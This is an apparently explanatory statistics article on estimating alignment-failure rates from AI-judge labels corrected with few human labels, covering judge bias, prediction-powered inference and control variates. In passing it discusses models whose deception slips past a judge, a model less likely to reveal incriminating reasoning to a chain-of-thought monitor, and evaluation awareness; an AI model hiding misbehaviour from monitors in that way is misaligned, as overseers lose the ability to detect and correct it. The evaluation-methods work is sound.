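# Statistically valid alignment evaluation with AI judges and few human labels

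## What judge-scored alignment metrics estimate, and why raw scores mislead

Alignment evaluation measures how often an AI model behaves in ways its developers or users would object to, such as lying, flattering, or complying with harmful requests. Having people read and classify every output is slow and expensive, so developers now leave most of this work to an AI judge, a language model that labels or scores another model's outputs. People check only a small share of the judge's work.

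Collecting more data does not correct an AI judge's mistakes. A judge that wrongly flags one honest answer in twenty will keep doing so however many answers it reads. Medical screening tests have the same problem, so the share of people who test positive is rarely the share who are ill. Rogan and Gladen published a correction for such tests in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI judges. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a more general approach. Both methods combine many cheap labels from a judge with a few expensive labels from humans. How far to trust the result depends on how the evaluator chose the outputs for humans to label, and on whether the judge makes similar errors on those outputs and on the rest.

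### The quantity to estimate

The estimand is the exact quantity an evaluation tries to measure. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) gives a typical example, the probability that a model's answer to a prompt drawn from a fixed distribution falls in a set of acceptable answers to that prompt. The definition doesn't specify who decides which answers are acceptable. According to the paper, this is usually human preference or a calibrated judge model, and its own experiments use a judge model. The choice changes the estimand, because the share of answers that humans would call deceptive can differ from the share that a particular judge would. Collecting many judge labels gives a precise estimate of only the judge's share.

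The choice of prompts matters just as much. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, OpenAI, 2026) gives two harassment figures for GPT-5.4. On prompts that OpenAI had picked because earlier models misbehaved on them, 21% of responses were unsafe. On ordinary ChatGPT traffic, the rate was 63.4 per 100,000 turns, or about 0.06%. Both numbers are right, but for different target distributions. A target distribution is the prompts, model and outputs that the evaluator wants to make a claim about.

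As a running example, suppose an evaluator wants to know how often a model gives deceptive answers on a stated set of prompts. She has N = 20,000 answers labeled only by a judge, and n = 500 more labeled by both the judge and a human. Let Y = 1 if humans would call an answer deceptive and Y = 0 if not, and let Ŷ be the judge's label for the same answer. The true rate θ is the average of Y over the target distribution. Suppose θ is 0.10, though the evaluator does not know this. The judge's sensitivity q1, the share of deceptive answers it flags, is 0.80. Its specificity q0, the share of honest answers it passes, is 0.95. The example treats human labels as the truth, though this assumption is open to doubt.

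Some judges score on a scale, so the evaluator needs a cutoff to turn each score into a yes or no. Anthropic used a cutoff when it tested whether its model Claude Mythos 5.2 recognises when it is being tested and acts on that. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10, and Anthropic reported that 43% scored 6 or above. A higher cutoff would lower the judge's sensitivity and raise its specificity, so the meaning of the 43% depends on the cutoff.

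### Sampling error and judge error

Suppose first that the evaluator ignores the judge and uses only the 500 human labels. The share of deceptive answers among them is her estimate of θ. A different random 500 would give a slightly different share. The variance of the estimate is its average squared distance from its own mean over repeated samples, and the standard error is the square root of the variance. For a share, the standard error is

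√(θ(1 − θ)/n) = √(0.10 × 0.90/500) ≈ 0.013.

The usual 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, here ±0.026. If her sample comes out at exactly 10%, the interval runs from 7.4% to 12.6%. Coverage is how often the intervals built by a method contain the true value over repeated sampling. A valid 95% interval has coverage of about 95%.

All this assumes that the estimate is centred in the right place. Bias is the gap between the average of an estimate over repeated samples and the true value. The average of randomly chosen human labels has no bias. The average of judge labels usually does, as the expected counts in the running example show:

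| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Honest | 900 | 17,100 | 18,000 |
| Total | 2,500 | 17,500 | 20,000 |

The judge flags 2,500 of 20,000 answers, or 12.5%. This is above the true 10% because the judge wrongly flags 900 honest answers and misses 400 deceptive ones. It still agrees with humans on 93.5% of answers, so high agreement does not rule out a biased estimate. The standard error of the judge's share is √(0.125 × 0.875/20,000) ≈ 0.0023, which gives an interval from 12.0% to 13.0%, far from the true value. Someone who saw the two intervals without knowing θ would probably prefer the judge's, because it is more than five times narrower.

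That interval is valid for the share of answers this judge would flag, but not for the share that humans would call deceptive, because its standard error depends only on N and the flag rate and doesn't account for the judge's mistakes. More judge labels make this problem worse, because they narrow the interval without correcting those mistakes. The intervals in the next table assume a sample flag rate of exactly 12.5%, and the coverage figures use the normal approximation.

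| Judge labels (N) | Interval around 12.5% | Coverage of the true 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.0% to 19.0% | 88% |
| 500 | 9.6% to 15.4% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 10.5% to 14.5% | 33% |
| 2,000 | 11.1% to 13.9% | 8% |
| 20,000 | 12.0% to 13.0% | practically 0% |

With 100 labels, the interval usually contains the true value only because it is so wide. As N grows, the interval narrows around 12.5% and stops containing the true value.

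Mean squared error, the variance plus the square of the bias, combines the two sources of error in one number. For the 20,000 uncorrected judge labels in this example, it is about 0.00063, and the bias accounts for 99% of it. An estimate from 143 human labels alone has the same mean squared error. Even an unlimited number of uncorrected judge labels would only match the accuracy of 144 or 145 human labels.

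### When the judge overstates and when it understates

The counts in the example generalise. A judge's flags come from two places: deceptive answers that it catches, and honest answers that it flags by mistake. Write p for the share it flags on average. Then

p = θq1 + (1 − θ)(1 − q0).

Subtracting θ from both sides gives the bias:

p − θ = (1 − θ)(1 − q0) − θ(1 − q1).

The first term on the right is the rate of false alarms across all outputs, and the second is the rate of misses. In the example they are 0.045 and 0.020, which leaves a bias of 0.025. The raw score overstates the true rate when false alarms outnumber misses and understates it when misses outnumber false alarms. The two balance when θ equals

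(1 − q0)/(2 − q0 − q1),

a threshold that Lee and colleagues derive. Below it the judge overstates, and above it the judge understates.

For the example's judge, the threshold is 0.05/0.25 = 0.20. It would flag 6.5% of answers at a true rate of 2%, more than three times the true rate, and 35% at a true rate of 40%. At exactly 20% its raw score is correct, but only because the misses and false alarms cancel. The threshold depends on the ratio of the two error rates, so it varies widely between judges. Lee and colleagues plot a judge with a false-alarm rate of 0.3 and a miss rate of 0.1, which overstates every true rate below 75%. In their extreme case, a judge with q1 = 1 and q0 = 0 flags every output, so its score is 100% whatever the model does.

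Serious misbehaviour is usually rare, so most alignment metrics are well below the threshold of any judge with an appreciable false-alarm rate. Rarity also makes the relative error large. Even if the model in the example never deceived anyone, the judge would flag 5% of its answers.

Comparing two models with the same judge cancels only part of the bias. Rearranging the formula gives p = (1 − q0) + (q1 + q0 − 1)θ, a straight line that starts at the false-alarm rate and, for this judge, has a slope of 0.75. If a developer halves the rate of deception from 10% to 5%, the judge's score falls from 12.5% to 8.75%, a drop of only 30%. The score moves in the right direction but understates the improvement, and even the direction depends on the judge having the same error rates on both models.

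### What developers report

A system card describes the tests a developer ran on a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares GPT-6 Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,218 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. Both models generated the next turn of each task. An automated monitor then read their chains of thought, the reasoning they write out before acting, and graded any misalignment from 0 to 4. It flagged 34 of Astra's turns at severity 3 or above (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%).

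The text reporting these counts gives no intervals and no human-checked error rate for the monitor. Sampling error is roughly ±0.021 percentage points for Astra and ±0.031 for Sol, so chance in the draw of tasks is unlikely to explain the gap in flags. But OpenAI also describes the result as 53% fewer severity-3 "actions", and estimating actions from flags requires the monitor's error rates. If, for illustration, the monitor wrongly flagged one harmless task in 2,000 (a specificity of 0.9995), it would produce about 27 false flags in each run. That would leave 7 genuine cases for Astra and 46 for Sol, a reduction of 85%. False alarms do occur. According to OpenAI, severity 4 has only ever come up as a false positive or in synthetic tests of the monitor.

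Williams and colleagues define their estimand more carefully. They used GPT-5 Thinking models to track 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT. They write that their rates refer to the outputs of these graders, which "have been validated but may be imperfect". The validation was earlier work for OpenAI's system cards. The error bars on their charts show one Bernoulli standard error, meaning the sampling error of a yes-or-no count. Even with a perfect grader, such bars would cover the true value only about 68% of the time, and they don't account for the grader's mistakes.

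The paper's main test compares forecasts from simulated conversations with rates in real traffic after release, and the two correlate strongly (r = 0.91 on a logarithmic scale). This is good evidence that the simulation resembles deployment, but much weaker evidence that the graders are accurate, because the same graders scored both sets of conversations. If they missed half of all lies in both settings, the correlation would be the same.

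A reported metric can have more decimal places than its accuracy supports. In the system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of the model's outputs would not violate its harassment policy, or 46.6 violations per 100,000 outputs. Williams and colleagues later measured a production rate of 63.4 per 100,000, which would make the figure 99.9366%. The two percentages differ in the second decimal place, and comparing them doesn't test whether humans would agree with the grader.

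Other comparisons appear as rankings. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 summarises an "automated behavioral audit" in which Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour and better than Mythos 5. A modest change in a judge's error rates from one model to the next could create or hide a slight difference.

Practice varies even within the Astra card, which does give 95% confidence intervals for its fixed set of jailbreak tests. These tests use adversarial prompts designed to get past the model's refusals. OpenAI also warns in the card that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with the new ones, because it changes its graders, policies and datasets over time. Published advice on error bars does not fully solve the problem either. Lee and colleagues point out that Miller's 2024 framework for benchmark confidence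 intervals assumes that the judge's labels are true.

### Random samples and shifts

A flag rate alone is not enough to determine how much of it is error. The judge in the running example would flag 12.5% of outputs at a true rate of 10%, but a judge with perfect specificity and 50% sensitivity would also flag 12.5% at a true rate of 25%. Human labels on some of the same outputs distinguish the two cases.

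How the evaluator picks those outputs matters. In a simple random sample, every output in the target distribution has the same chance of being labelled by humans. Among 500 such answers, humans would find about 50 deceptive. The judge would flag 40 of those and 22 or 23 honest ones. It would therefore flag about 12.5% of the sample, compared with the humans' 10%, and the gap of 2.5 points estimates its bias on the other 20,000. Checking only the outputs the judge has flagged would not estimate this bias. A reviewer who read Astra's 34 flagged turns could count the false alarms but not any misses, which would be among the other 54,184 turns.

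The labelled sample often comes from an older model, a different set of prompts, or last year's traffic, and whether it still helps depends on what has changed.

Covariate shift means that the mix of prompts, outputs or raters changes, but how humans label any particular combination of them does not. For example, an evaluator faces covariate shift if her human labels cover mostly coding questions and she wants to estimate a rate for all chat traffic.

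Label shift means that the true rate changes while the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. If training cuts deception from 10% to 4% and the remaining deception is no harder to spot, the example's judge flags 8%. Its bias has grown from 2.5 points to 4, so the gap measured on the old sample is now too small, but the old error rates still apply.

Judge-error shift is a change in the judge's error rates, for example when the evaluator starts testing a different model. Suppose a new model deceives in 12% of its answers, but so smoothly that the judge's sensitivity drops to 0.50. The judge then flags 10.4%, down from 12.5%, and the more deceptive model looks more honest. The Astra comparison has this risk. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its chain of thought, which the monitor checked. If the monitor caught Astra's serious misbehaviour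 half as often as Sol's, and raised no false alarms, Astra's 34 flags would represent as much misbehaviour as 68 of Sol's, close to Sol's actual 73.

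## Prediction-powered inference with a random human sample

Suppose none of these shifts has happened. The evaluator draws the 500 answers for her human raters at random from the same target distribution as the other 20,000, and the same judge scores both sets. Prediction-powered inference takes the judge's average score on the large set and subtracts the judge's average error on the small set.

### The estimator

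The calculation starts with the judge-only outputs. In the running example the judge flags 2,500 of 20,000 answers, so its average is 0.125.

The correction, called the rectifier, is the average of Y − Ŷ (human label minus judge label) over the n outputs in the labelled sample. An answer counts as +1 if the judge missed a deception, −1 if it flagged an honest answer, and 0 if it agreed with the human. If the judge misses 10 of the 50 deceptive answers in the sample and flags 22 honest ones, the rectifier is (10 − 22)/500 = −0.024.

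Adding the two gives the estimate of θ:

θ̂ = (average of Ŷ over the N outputs) + (average of Y − Ŷ over the n outputs).

Here it is 0.125 − 0.024 = 0.101. The proof that this estimate has no bias takes two lines. With E for the average over repeated sampling,

E[θ̂] = E[Ŷ] + E[Y − Ŷ]

= E[Ŷ] + E[Y] − E[Ŷ] = E[Y] = θ.

The judge's average cancels out, whatever its value. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) gives the same argument for adding AI predictions to opinion polls. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, show that it holds for AI judges at any sample size. For example, if a judge flags everything, its average is 1, the rectifier is the human rate minus 1, and their sum is the human rate.

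The cancellation requires E[Ŷ] to be the same in both sets. Several of the premises below ensure this.

### The interval

The two sets are independent samples, so their variances add:

Var(θ̂) = Var(Ŷ)/N + Var(Y − Ŷ)/n.

The 95% interval is θ̂ ± 1.96 times the square root of this, with variances computed from the data. For yes-or-no labels Var(Ŷ) is p(1 − p), where p is again the share the judge flags on average. Chen and colleagues' formula for the other variance, in this notation, is

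Var(Y − Ŷ) = (1 − θ)(1 − q0) + θ(1 − q1) − (p − θ)².

The first two terms add up to the share of outputs on which the judge and the human disagree. The last term is the square of the judge's bias, which is subtracted because a constant error is easy to correct.

In the running example, the disagreement rate is 0.065 and the squared bias is 0.0006, so Var(Y − Ŷ) is about 0.064. Dividing by the 500 human labels gives 0.000129. The sampling variance of the judge's labels, 0.109/20,000, adds only 0.000005. The standard error is therefore 0.0116 and the interval is ±0.023, compared with ±0.026 from the human labels alone.

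That is a modest gain for 20,000 extra labels. About 96% of the remaining variance comes from the 500 human-checked answers, and even unlimited judge labels would only narrow the interval to ±0.022.

### How a judge can make the interval wider

A bad judge can't bias the estimate, but it can add noise. Suppose a second judge has sensitivity 0.70 and specificity 0.90. These figures don't look terrible, and the judge agrees with humans on 88% of answers.

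| Source of the estimate | Agreement with humans | Variance per human-labelled answer | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans only | – | 0.090 | ±0.026 |
| Running example's judge | 93.5% | 0.064 | ±0.023 |
| Second judge | 88% | 0.116 | ±0.030 |
| A judge that is always wrong | 0% | 0.360 | ±0.053 |

With the second judge, the evaluator would have done better without the judge's labels. When N is much larger than n, the judge helps only if Var(Y − Ŷ) is smaller than Var(Y), which is θ(1 − θ). *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) gives the same condition as Var(Ŷ) < 2Cov(Y, Ŷ), where the covariance measures how much the two labels vary together.

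The condition is hard to meet when the behaviour is rare. At a true rate of 10%, a judge with 80% sensitivity makes the interval wider than the human labels alone would give once its specificity falls below about 92%. At a true rate of 1%, even the running example's judge would more than double the width of the interval, from ±0.9 to ±2.0 percentage points, because its false alarms would far outnumber the real cases.

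A judge that raises many false alarms makes the variance higher than that of the human sample alone. Some descriptions of the method understate this. *Direct domain estimation via regression-tree-assisted estimators in the production of official statistics* (2026) describes a poor predictor as only returning the variance to the sample's level, which is true of a predictor whose output hardly varies. The usual remedy is to give the judge a weight below 1.

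### What the guarantee assumes

The human labels must be a random draw from the target distribution. If deceptive answers were twice as likely as honest ones to reach the raters, the human-only estimate would average 18.2% and the prediction-powered one 12.0%, against a true 10%. Using the judge reduces the bias here but does not remove it, and collecting more labels in the same way would not reduce it further. Song and colleagues tested this kind of selection on 46,418 housing records. They made homes above a price cutoff two, five or ten times as likely to enter the labelled sample, then estimated how price relates to income and other features. Every method they tried was biased, including the one that used only the labelled records, and the bias generally grew with the multiplier.

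They also warn that no one can fully confirm this premise from the data, since a proper check would need the missing labels. An evaluator is better placed than most researchers, because she can choose the 500 answers with a random number generator. She still has to make sure that the raters finish them all. If they skip long or upsetting answers, the sample is no longer random.

The same judge, with the same prompt, must score both sets. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, points out that providers often update language models without notice, so the judge that scored the labelled sample may not be the one that scores the rest. Suppose an update lowers the example judge's specificity from 0.95 to 0.93 between the two runs. The new version flags 14.3% of answers, the old rectifier subtracts 2.5 points, and the estimate averages 11.8%. The 95% interval then contains the true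 value only about two times in three. The evaluator can fix this by running the new version on the 500 labelled answers as well, which needs no new human labels. The judge must also return a label for every output. If it refuses to score some harmful answers, a fixed rule such as "count refusals as flags" keeps the estimate unbiased, provided the evaluator applies it to both sets.

Prediction-powered inference requires a judge that was not tuned on the labelled sample. If an evaluator rewrites the judge's prompt until it agrees with her 500 human labels, the judge will make fewer errors on those answers than on others. The rectifier then corrects too little, and the interval is too narrow. Song and colleagues measured this effect, which they call double-dipping, by training a prediction model on 1,000 outside records plus the same 1,000 records they later used to compute the correction. The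 resulting 90% intervals were about a third as wide as those from labelled data alone, but for three of the four regression coefficients they contained the true value only 47% to 54% of the time. Training on the outside records alone restored coverage to between 88% and 97%.

Choosing among a few prompts probably overfits much less than training a model does, but tuning on separate labels is safer. When human labels are too scarce for that, Zrnic and Candès (2023) show in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* how to use the same labelled sample for both tuning and estimation. Their method splits the sample into parts and predicts each part with a model trained on the others, so no output's prediction comes from a model trained on its label. They found this consistently more powerful than setting aside a fixed share of the labels for training.

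The outputs must be independent of one another. Ten answers to one prompt, or ten turns of one conversation, tend to share the same judge errors, so they carry less information than ten unrelated answers. The estimate stays unbiased, but the formula understates its variance. Suppose the 500 human labels cover 50 prompts with ten answers each, and errors on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3. The rectifier's variance is then 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times what the formula gives, and the nominal 95% interval covers the true value only about 70% of the time. Labelling one answer per prompt avoids the problem. Otherwise the evaluator should compute the variance between prompts instead of between answers. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* refers to versions of the method for clustered samples.

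Finally, the labelled sample must be large enough for the normal approximation behind the figure 1.96 to hold. The estimate is exactly unbiased at any sample size, but the interval's 95% coverage relies on a large sample. The number of disagreements matters more than the number of labels. The 32 disagreements in the worked example are probably enough, but two or three would not be.

### The 2023 paper and its ancestors

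The name comes from an article in *Science*. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, in *Prediction-powered inference* (2023), set out a protocol with three steps. The researcher first picks an estimand. She then chooses a measure of fit, which shows how well each candidate value matches the predictions, and a rectifier, which measures the prediction error relevant to that estimand. The interval consists of every candidate value for which fit and rectifier add up to nearly zero. (In the article the rectifier for a mean is Ŷ − Y, the reverse of the sign used here.)

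The article's main claim is that the interval is valid for "any machine-learning algorithm and any underlying data distribution". The proof supports this, but the basic protocol assumes that both datasets are random samples from the same population, so "any distribution" means any one distribution shared by both. The article treats some kinds of distribution shift separately.

The researchers took datasets from fields such as astronomy, proteomics and remote sensing, hid most of the known labels, and compared three approaches. Treating predictions as true gave an interval that missed the true value in every case. Prediction-powered inference and the classical method were both valid. To show that more than 20% of galaxies have spiral arms, prediction-powered inference needed 189 labelled images and the classical method needed 449. For a claim about median gene expression, the gap was much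 smaller, 764 labels against 900.

The article also describes its intervals as narrower than classical ones, but no theorem guarantees this. The same month, Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), two of whom co-wrote the article, acknowledged in *PPI++* that inaccurate predictions can make the original method's intervals worse than those from labelled data alone.

The estimator itself is much older. The statistician Jerzy Neyman showed in 1934 that large random samples give intervals with a controlled error rate "whatever the unknown properties of the population", according to *Sample survey theory and methods*, a history of the field. The *Science* article makes a similar promise. Neyman's last contribution to survey sampling, according to *Paradigms in Statistical Inference for Finite Populations*, was a theory of double sampling, in which the researcher takes a cheap measurement on a large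 sample and an expensive one on a smaller sample. In 1946 Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz proposed a version for postal surveys that sent interviewers to a subsample of the people who had not replied.

Cassel, Särndal and Wretman published this formula in 1976 as the difference estimator. It adds the average prediction over a whole population to the average error on a random sample. Mozer's comparison shows that it is identical to the 2023 estimator for a mean. Hofer, Maynez and colleagues (2024) remark in *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* that machine-learning researchers were mostly unaware of it. Mozer credits the newer work with extending the idea well beyond means and totals, and with providing software that makes it easy to use.

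Survey statisticians usually treat the population as fixed, so the only randomness is in which units get labelled. Applied here, this approach estimates the rate among exactly these 20,500 answers. The 2023 framework treats the answers as draws from a larger process, so its interval is for the rate the model would show on further prompts of the same kind. The margins of error are nearly the same (±0.022 for the fixed set and ±0.023 for the process), but a safety claim about future behaviour requires the second interpretation.

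### Comparisons, win rates and regression

Evaluators often want to compare two models, which requires a separate rectifier for each. Mozer shows that a single rectifier, pooled over both groups, cancels when the evaluator subtracts one estimate from the other, leaving the judge's raw difference uncorrected. In the previous section's example, deception fell from 10% to 5%, but the judge's score fell by only 3.75 points because its bias was 2.5 points on the first model and 3.75 on the second. A pooled rectifier would still give a drop of 3.75 points, however many human labels went into it. With separate rectifiers, the estimated drop is 5 points on average, which is correct.

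A win rate is the share of prompts on which humans prefer one model's answer to another's. Setting Y = 1 when the human prefers the first answer makes it an ordinary mean, as Chen and colleagues note, so the same formulas apply. A judge can disagree with humans more often here and still narrow the interval, because win rates are often near 50%, where the variance θ(1 − θ) peaks at 0.25. With 500 human labels and 20,000 judge labels, a judge that agrees with humans on only 80% of comparisons, erring equally in both directions, narrows the interval from ±0.044 to ±0.040. The second judge in the table widened the interval even though it agreed with humans more often.

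*Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues, 2024) ranks models by their chance of beating a randomly chosen rival. It estimates these win rates from many comparisons by a judge, corrected with a few by humans. It then builds a joint confidence region for all the win rates and uses it to give each model a rank-set, the positions that model could plausibly hold. If the region does not separate two models, their rank-sets overlap. In tests on human votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots, these rank-sets were more likely to contain the true ranking than rank-sets from the judge alone.

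Regression coefficients describe how an outcome varies with features of the data, for instance whether deception is more common in long conversations. For linear regression the recipe has the same two parts:

coefficient = (regression of Ŷ on the features, over the N outputs) + (regression of Y − Ŷ on the features, over the n outputs).

Suppose the true rate is 10% in both short and long conversations, but the judge's specificity is 0.95 on short ones and 0.90 on long ones. The judge flags 12.5% of short conversations and 17% of long ones, so length appears to raise the rate by 4.5 points. The rectifier averages −2.5 points on short conversations and −7 on long ones, so regressing it on length gives a slope of −4.5 points, which cancels the spurious effect.

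The general version works with a loss function, which measures how badly a candidate value fits the data. The estimate is the value that minimises

(average loss with Ŷ, over N) + (average loss with Y, over n) − (average loss with Ŷ, over n).

The two judge terms cancel on average, as in the proof for the mean. Choosing squared distance as the loss gives back the original estimator. Logistic regression, the usual choice for yes-or-no outcomes, also fits this form. The 2023 article handled it by testing a grid of candidate values, which is impractical for more than two or three coefficients. *PPI++* replaced the grid with a direct calculation of the estimate and its standard error.

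This also covers the common kind of leaderboard that ranks models by Bradley–Terry ratings, as *SciArena* (2025) does for questions about scientific literature. These ratings are the coefficients of a logistic regression. Each comparison has a feature equal to 1 for the model shown first and −1 for the model shown second, and the outcome is whether the first one won. A judge's votes, corrected with a smaller set of human votes, can therefore produce ratings with valid intervals, but the intervals may be too wide to be useful. Chatzi and colleagues report that a concurrent study by other researchers applied prediction-powered inference to Bradley–Terry ratings and got intervals so wide and overlapping that they would have revealed little about the order of the models.

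## Control variates and the weight given to the judge

An evaluator can keep a noisy judge from widening the interval by giving its labels less than full weight. The idea comes from computer simulation, where statisticians have long used control variates to reduce random error. A control variate has a known average and is correlated with the quantity they want to measure.

Suppose a researcher weighs 50 adults to estimate the average weight in a town, and the town's records give the average height of all its adults. Her 50 people are on average 2 cm taller than the town's adults, so they are probably heavier too. If each extra centimetre goes with about 0.9 kg, she should subtract 1.8 kg from her sample's average weight. This works as long as height varies with weight and the town's average height is right, even if height is a poor measure of weight.

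For an evaluator, the judge's label takes the place of height. In the running example, the judge's flag rate over 20,000 answers is accurate to within about half a percentage point. Suppose that rate is 12.5%, but the judge flags 70 of the 500 labelled answers, or 14%. The labelled sample probably contains, by chance, too many answers of the kind this judge flags. If the human raters call 55 of the 500 deceptive, or 11%, that figure is probably too high as well.

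### The best weight

The estimator subtracts part of the judge's excess from the human average:

θ̂ = (average of Y over n) + λ × (average of Ŷ over N − average of Ŷ over n).

λ is the judge weight. The estimate uses only the human labels at λ = 0, and at λ = 1 its terms rearrange into the judge's average plus the rectifier, which is prediction-powered inference. As before, the judge's average cancels out, so the estimate is unbiased for any λ fixed in advance. For the unlucky sample above, λ = 0.60 gives 0.110 + 0.60 × (0.125 − 0.140) = 0.101, while λ = 1 overcorrects to 0.095.

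The best λ is the one that minimises the variance, which is

Var(θ̂) = Var(Y)/n − 2λ Cov(Y, Ŷ)/n + λ² Var(Ŷ)(1/n + 1/N).

The middle term is the noise that the judge cancels, and the last is the noise that it adds. The first of these grows with λ and the second with λ², so a little weight always helps if the covariance is positive, and too much always hurts. Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives

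λ = Cov(Y, Ŷ) / [(1 + n/N) Var(Ŷ)].

Putting this back into the variance leaves

Var(θ̂) = (Var(Y)/n) × [1 − ρ²/(1 + n/N)],

where ρ is the correlation between human and judge labels, Cov(Y, Ŷ)/√(Var(Y) Var(Ŷ)). When N is much larger than n, the variance is simply 1 − ρ² times that of the human labels alone.

For yes-or-no labels, the covariance is θ(1 − θ)J, where J is Youden's J, the judge's sensitivity plus its specificity minus 1. J is zero when the judge's labels carry no information. In the running example J = 0.75, so the covariance is 0.09 × 0.75 = 0.0675. With Var(Ŷ) = 0.109, this gives λ ≈ 0.60 and ρ² ≈ 0.46. The 95% interval is ±0.0195, compared with ±0.026 for human labels alone and ±0.023 at λ = 1. Without the judge, an evaluator would need about 910 human labels to get an interval this narrow.

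| Judge | Best λ | ρ² | Interval at λ = 1 | Interval at best λ | Human labels needed to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity 0.80, specificity 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.46 | ±0.023 | ±0.0195 | 910 |
| Sensitivity 0.70, specificity 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.24 | ±0.030 | ±0.023 | 650 |
| Flags 12.5% of answers at random | 0 | 0 | ±0.039 | ±0.026 | 500 |
| Always wrong | −0.98 | 1 | ±0.053 | ±0.004 | 20,500 |

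The judge with specificity 0.90, which did harm at full weight, now helps. The judge that is always wrong becomes as useful as a perfect one, because a negative weight reverses its labels.

The weight does not have to be exact. Any λ between zero and twice the best value gives a more precise estimate than the human labels alone. Full weight (λ = 1) therefore helps with the running example's judge, whose limit is 1.2, but not with the weaker one, whose limit is 0.78. A weight of 0.4 or 0.8 in the running example would still give ±0.0204. An evaluator could reuse a weight from an earlier evaluation, and a wrong weight would lose some precision but introduce no bias.

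Weighting also keeps the judge from widening the interval when the behaviour is rare. At a true rate of 1%, full weight more than doubled the interval's width. The best weight for the running example's judge is 0.13, which gives ±0.83 percentage points, only slightly narrower than the ±0.87 from humans alone.

### PPI++

The covariance in the formula for λ depends on the human labels, so the evaluator has to estimate it. *PPI++* estimates the covariance from the labelled sample and the variance of the judge's labels from all the outputs, then calculates λ from the two estimates. Angelopoulos and colleagues call this power tuning. For a mean, the result is the control-variate estimator. For a regression coefficient, λ multiplies the two judge terms in the loss.

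In their simulation, tuning helped most when the predictions were moderately noisy. They drew true values with variance 1 and made predictions by adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, 1 or 2. The tuned method behaved like plain prediction-powered inference at 0.1 and like the human-only estimate at 2, but it clearly beat both at 1. At that level, the prediction error has the same variance as the true values, so giving the predictions full weight gains nothing over the human-only estimate. A weight of one half would halve the variance if predictions were unlimited.

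*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) gives the judge a separate weight for each pair of models, so that it can count for less on pairs where it is inaccurate. In the paper's simulations, the average weight approached one for a perfect judge and zero for an uninformative one.

### The cost of estimating the weight

Angelopoulos and colleagues say their intervals "always improve on classical intervals". Their proof covers large samples, but evaluators need a judge most when human labels are few. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) analyzes small samples, assuming unlimited judge labels.

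If the judge's scores are uncorrelated with the human labels, the best weight is zero, but the estimated weight will usually differ slightly from zero and add some noise. For normally distributed data, this multiplies the variance by 1 + 1/(n − 1), where n is the number of human labels. The increase is 5% with 20 labels and 0.2% with 500. The tuned estimate has lower variance than the human-only estimate only if the correlation between the judge's scores and the human labels is larger than 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.24 for 20 labels and 0.045 for 500. Lavenberg and Welch published the same variance penalty for control variates in 1981.

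Using the same labels to choose λ and to compute the estimate also causes bias. For a yes-or-no judge, Mani and colleagues' formula for this bias reduces to −λ(1 − 2p)/n, where p is the judge's flag rate. In the running example, the bias is −0.09 percentage points, less than a tenth of the standard error. With 20 labels, it would be −2.3 points, compared with a true rate of 10%.

A more practical problem is that the usual variance formula treats the estimated λ as if it were known in advance. Mani and colleagues prove that the resulting variance estimate is never higher than the human-only one, even when the true variance is higher. In their test on data from AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, the predictions had a correlation of 0.81 with the true labels. With 20 labels, the tuned intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time, less often than the human-only intervals.

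Cross-fitting, the kind of sample splitting that Zrnic and Candès use for tuning a judge, avoids both problems. The evaluator estimates λ on each half of the labelled sample, applies it to the other half, and averages the two results. The estimate is then exactly unbiased, and in the AlphaFold test its coverage matched that of the human-only method. However, splitting the sample makes λ noisier. Mani and colleagues' exact formula implies that cross-fitting would add about 5% to the variance in the running example. With 20 labels instead of 500, it would make the variance about a quarter higher than that of the human labels alone. The judge's correlation of 0.68 is far above the threshold for normal data, but rare yes-or-no labels need larger samples than that simple rule suggests.

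### Savings in practice

Before AI judges were common, Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) applied control variates to language evaluation in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*. They based the control variate on automatic metrics such as ROUGE, which counts the word overlap between a system's answer and a reference answer. They collected about 10,000 human judgments of machine-written summaries and answers to questions. The control variate cut the cost of human evaluation by only 7% to 13%.

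The metrics were the main obstacle. ROUGE ranked whole systems much as humans did, but its correlation with human judgment on the individual answers of one question-answering system was 0.31. The square of that correlation is about 0.10, which is consistent with the small savings. Chaganty and colleagues also proved that no other unbiased estimator built from the same metric and human ratings has a lower worst-case variance, so a different formula would not have helped. Halving the number of labels requires a correlation of at least 0.71, and more if the raters are inconsistent, as they were in this study.

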